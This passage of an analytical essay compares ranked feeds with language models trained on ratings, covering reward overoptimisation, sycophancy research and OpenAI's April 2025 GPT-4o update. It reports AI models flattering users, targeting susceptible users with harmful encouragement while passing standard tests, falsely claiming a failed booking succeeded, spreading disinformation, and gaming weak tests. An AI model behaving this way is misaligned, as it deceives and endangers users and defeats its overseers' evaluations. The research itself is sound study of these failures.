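| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline is slow because making the pool ten times as large adds only about 2.3 to KL. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point for a similar gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

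The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

If the proxies' errors had been normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the language model writes answers unlike any the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gains eroded more slowly. The penalty for drift made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model.

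Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at nearly four times the sponge's score, although the gold model scored that description below average. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a definition of a pothole. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores were not a reliable measure of riddle answers either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people intend.

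Later experiments have found similar curves in other settings. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure how much collecting more comparisons helps. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that gain by only about 40%. A developer can therefore delay the turning point by collecting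 more comparisons, but this soon becomes expensive.

Training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, using other language models as judges. They measured "true" quality with a gold model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, so this measure was itself a kind of engagement. Judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test than judges that answered immediately. But in the main comparison, the model trained with the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the model trained with the other judge peaked at 961.

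The judges that answered at once produced a higher peak than the judges that reasoned first in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference, and a follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Still, a developer who chooses a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test may choose the wrong one.

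The turning-point claim is much better supported here than anywhere in the research on feeds, and the curves rise and fall as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts. But the target in all of these experiments was another model's judgement, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### Whether raters reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. The Great Wall example assumes that raters prefer agreement, and the evidence for this is mixed.

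Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a larger sample made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The same optimization can therefore make a model more honest or more sycophantic, depending on whether correcting or agreeing with the user earns a higher reward.

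Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human choices themselves in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. That gap of 10.6 points is about the size of the lean in the Great Wall example. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and only 1.5 points in a dataset called Community Alignment.

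Much of this preference was reasonable, because users are often right and answers should agree with them when they are. The preference is worrying when users are wrong. When users made invalid moral or personal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, partly because they believe the mistakes in it. The contrast between the two datasets fits this idea but doesn't establish it, since they differ in many other ways.

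Some of the sycophancy may also predate the ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers found sycophancy in models with no preference training, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models. An early origin would fit Shapira's formula, in which training amplifies answers the starting model already gives.

Sycophancy is hard to measure. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on one, which mostly checks whether a model gives in to users on factual questions, and the least on the other, which includes personal conflicts. A company that reduced sycophancy on one test could still miss the sycophancy measured by the other.

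### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed memory and other features.

In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

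The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with HH because it flattered users and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the team's impressions against numerical results, and it released HH. ChatGPT told one user, who was joking, that a cafe serving soggy cereal had potential as a business. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

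OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably added to the shift. Employees gave the Times a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on conversations users liked.

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model is strong evidence for the divergence claim by the company's own standard, since its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. It is also a better example of an alignment failure than most feeds, because the company was trying to avoid the behaviour it got. But managers went ahead with the release after staff had warned them, so the failure wasn't due to measurement alone. The A/B test used much the same signal as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal that users' approval was a poor guide. Facebook had the same problem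 when it judged changes to MSI by their effect on MSI.

What ordinary users wanted is less clear. The people who complained online were the most vocal, and those in the A/B test had liked HH. Nobody seems to have asked a random sample of users, after a few weeks, which version they would keep.

OpenAI corrected the error far faster than Facebook corrected its ranking, but the correction was partial, because OpenAI went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognizing distress. Some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. The fix was real, but it had reduced engagement, and the company was then under pressure to win that engagement back. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal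 of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and the cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't establish what caused the symptoms, but with this many users, even a rare failure could affect hundreds of thousands of people.

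### Simulated users and audiences

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to take training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings much further than OpenAI had. Other language models played the users and rated a small Llama model's answers. The researchers trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process.

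In one setting, users were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up to answers that supported it. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them. In another, a travel-booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim it had made the booking because users couldn't see the error.

The researchers then changed the drug-taking setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details of their background. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else normal advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model looked the same as before training.

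Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Harmful behaviour fell only a little even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove bad conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by mentioning the weather.

Williams and colleagues created the susceptible users themselves, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. It does show that a model can learn to find such people through training if they exist. In a third setting, the model steered undecided users towards a harmful choice because they gave better ratings afterwards, which is the behaviour the user-change claim describes. Recommenders had done something similar in simulations, but these models started as safety-trained chatbots and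 did it in ordinary language. Training over longer conversations of up to ten turns added little harm, apparently because the training was too unstable.

Approval can come from an audience as well as from users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for an audience, as creators do. Two models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between pairs of these texts. El and Zou trained each model on the winning texts and, in the version below, on the audience's comments as well.

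| Model and task | Win rate against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that Qwen posted 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is correct but amounts to about three more disinformation posts in every hundred. Llama became more popular there while posting less disinformation, so winning approval doesn't always require dishonesty. The paper's summary is also a little misleading because it pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

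The simulated audience was fairly realistic for sales. When real people compared Llama's pitches before and after training, they chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time.

### What agreement does to people

Experiments suggest why approval is a risky signal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Cheng and colleagues also report in the preprint that participants rated the sycophantic answers higher, trusted them more and were more willing to return to the model.

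On the user-change claim, these results are close to those of the experiments on X's feed. The model changed what people were willing to do and made them more likely to come back, but nobody showed that the first effect caused the second. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points to one way it could. If talking to friends starts to seem like hard work, a chatbot becomes more attractive by comparison.

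*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Although its standard chatbot was measurably sycophantic, people who consulted it made more accurate choices on average where there was a right answer, and their choices became more alike. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this convergence. The study also found little sign that competition or users' own choices push companies towards more distorting sycophancy, though it leaves open that politics and other matters of identity might be different.

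These findings are compatible. A flattering adviser can be better than none and still worse than a frank one.

### Feeds and reward models compared

| | Ranked feed | Language model trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | What viewers do | What raters, users or other models think of an answer |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Mostly comparisons collected before training |
| What the system produces | An order for existing posts | New text |
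| Who adapts to the score | Creators | The model itself |
| Limits on optimization | The pool of posts, weak predictions, users leaving | The penalty for drift, early stopping, checks before release |
| Who bears the loss | Users and society | Users and the people they deal with |

A rater who compares two answers judges them deliberately, so a rating is closer to a survey answer than to a click. The divergence claim is therefore weaker for ratings, but it still applies because raters can prefer a pleasant answer to a true one. It applies almost unchanged to thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and to return visits, which are ordinary engagement.

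The claim about user change also depends on who supplies the signal. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor its flattery. It may have a lot of information about a user, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. Memory features could therefore make chatbots more like feeds even if the reward model stays the same.

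Slow feedback makes the turning-point claim more plausible for language models than for feeds. As training continues, the model's answers look less and less like those the raters saw, and the reward model's mistakes go uncorrected, whereas a feed collects new reactions to whatever it shows. Gao and colleagues calculate that gathering fresh comparisons between rounds of training would improve the final result, but they didn't test this. One drawback of fresh feedback is that a system can learn from changes it caused in its users.

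Gao and colleagues studied two kinds of optimization, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling is more like a feed, since both score a pool of candidates and show the highest-scoring ones. X ranks a few thousand posts per request. If the errors in its scores behave like those of a reward model, enlarging the pool would do damage only slowly. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, towards answers it would almost never have written before the training. The severity claim is therefore more plausible for a system that generates content than for one that selects it.

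The claim that creators adapt to what a recommender system rewards also applies to language models, with the model in the creator's place. French publishers were slow to add videos after Instagram began to favour them, but Williams's model changed its behaviour within a few rounds of training. Feeds also have thousands of creators who try different things, whereas a single update to a popular chatbot changes the answers that hundreds of millions of people get.

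The correction claim looks stronger for language models during training. A developer can save earlier versions, compare them using a judge that played no part in the training, and release the best one. No creator loses income from the change, and no user has formed a habit yet. This works only if the judge is good, and a company can easily leave out the relevant check, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it lacked checks for sycophancy.

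After a model is released, the company's incentive to fix an error depends on who notices the harm. A user whose program crashes will complain or try a competitor, so the company has a reason to fix the problem. If the model wrongly tells a user that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, the user may be delighted, and the other person can't rate the response. The company then gains from the error, just as a company that runs a feed gains from a post that keeps people arguing.

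### Tasks a computer can check

The comparison with feeds is most misleading when training doesn't depend on human approval. Developers also train models on problems whose answers software can check, such as programs that must pass a set of tests or mathematical proofs that a proof checker must accept, and flattery doesn't help an answer pass these checks.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish faults in what people reward from faults in how a checker is specified. If raters prefer agreement, a reward model that favours agreement has learned its task correctly. If a checker gives high marks to wrong answers, someone has specified it badly, and the developer can repair it without changing anybody's preferences.

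A test can still be a poor proxy. If a developer checks a sorting program on only three lists, a model could earn full marks by writing a program that stores the three correct results. Stronger optimization makes the model more likely to find such tricks, so the divergence and turning-point claims still apply, but the user-change claim does not because no user is involved. Research on feeds offers little help with this problem, since nobody has a program that can check whether a post was worth reading.

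Feeds can also be misleading evidence about proxy objectives, because their operators often wanted engagement for its own sake. OpenAI combines several rewards, including ones for correctness and safety, and says the April update weakened the main one, which had kept flattery under control. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes long-winded answers, flattery and invented reasoning as different ways of exploiting a weakness that all learned proxies share and that grows with scale. The weakness may grow with stronger optimization, but in Gao's experiments larger reward models were harder to exploit, and larger language models did not exploit them more.

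How much the comparison matters therefore depends on what people use chatbots for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. A proof checker can't determine whether someone should leave their husband, so developers still have to rely on somebody's opinion of the answer to questions like that.
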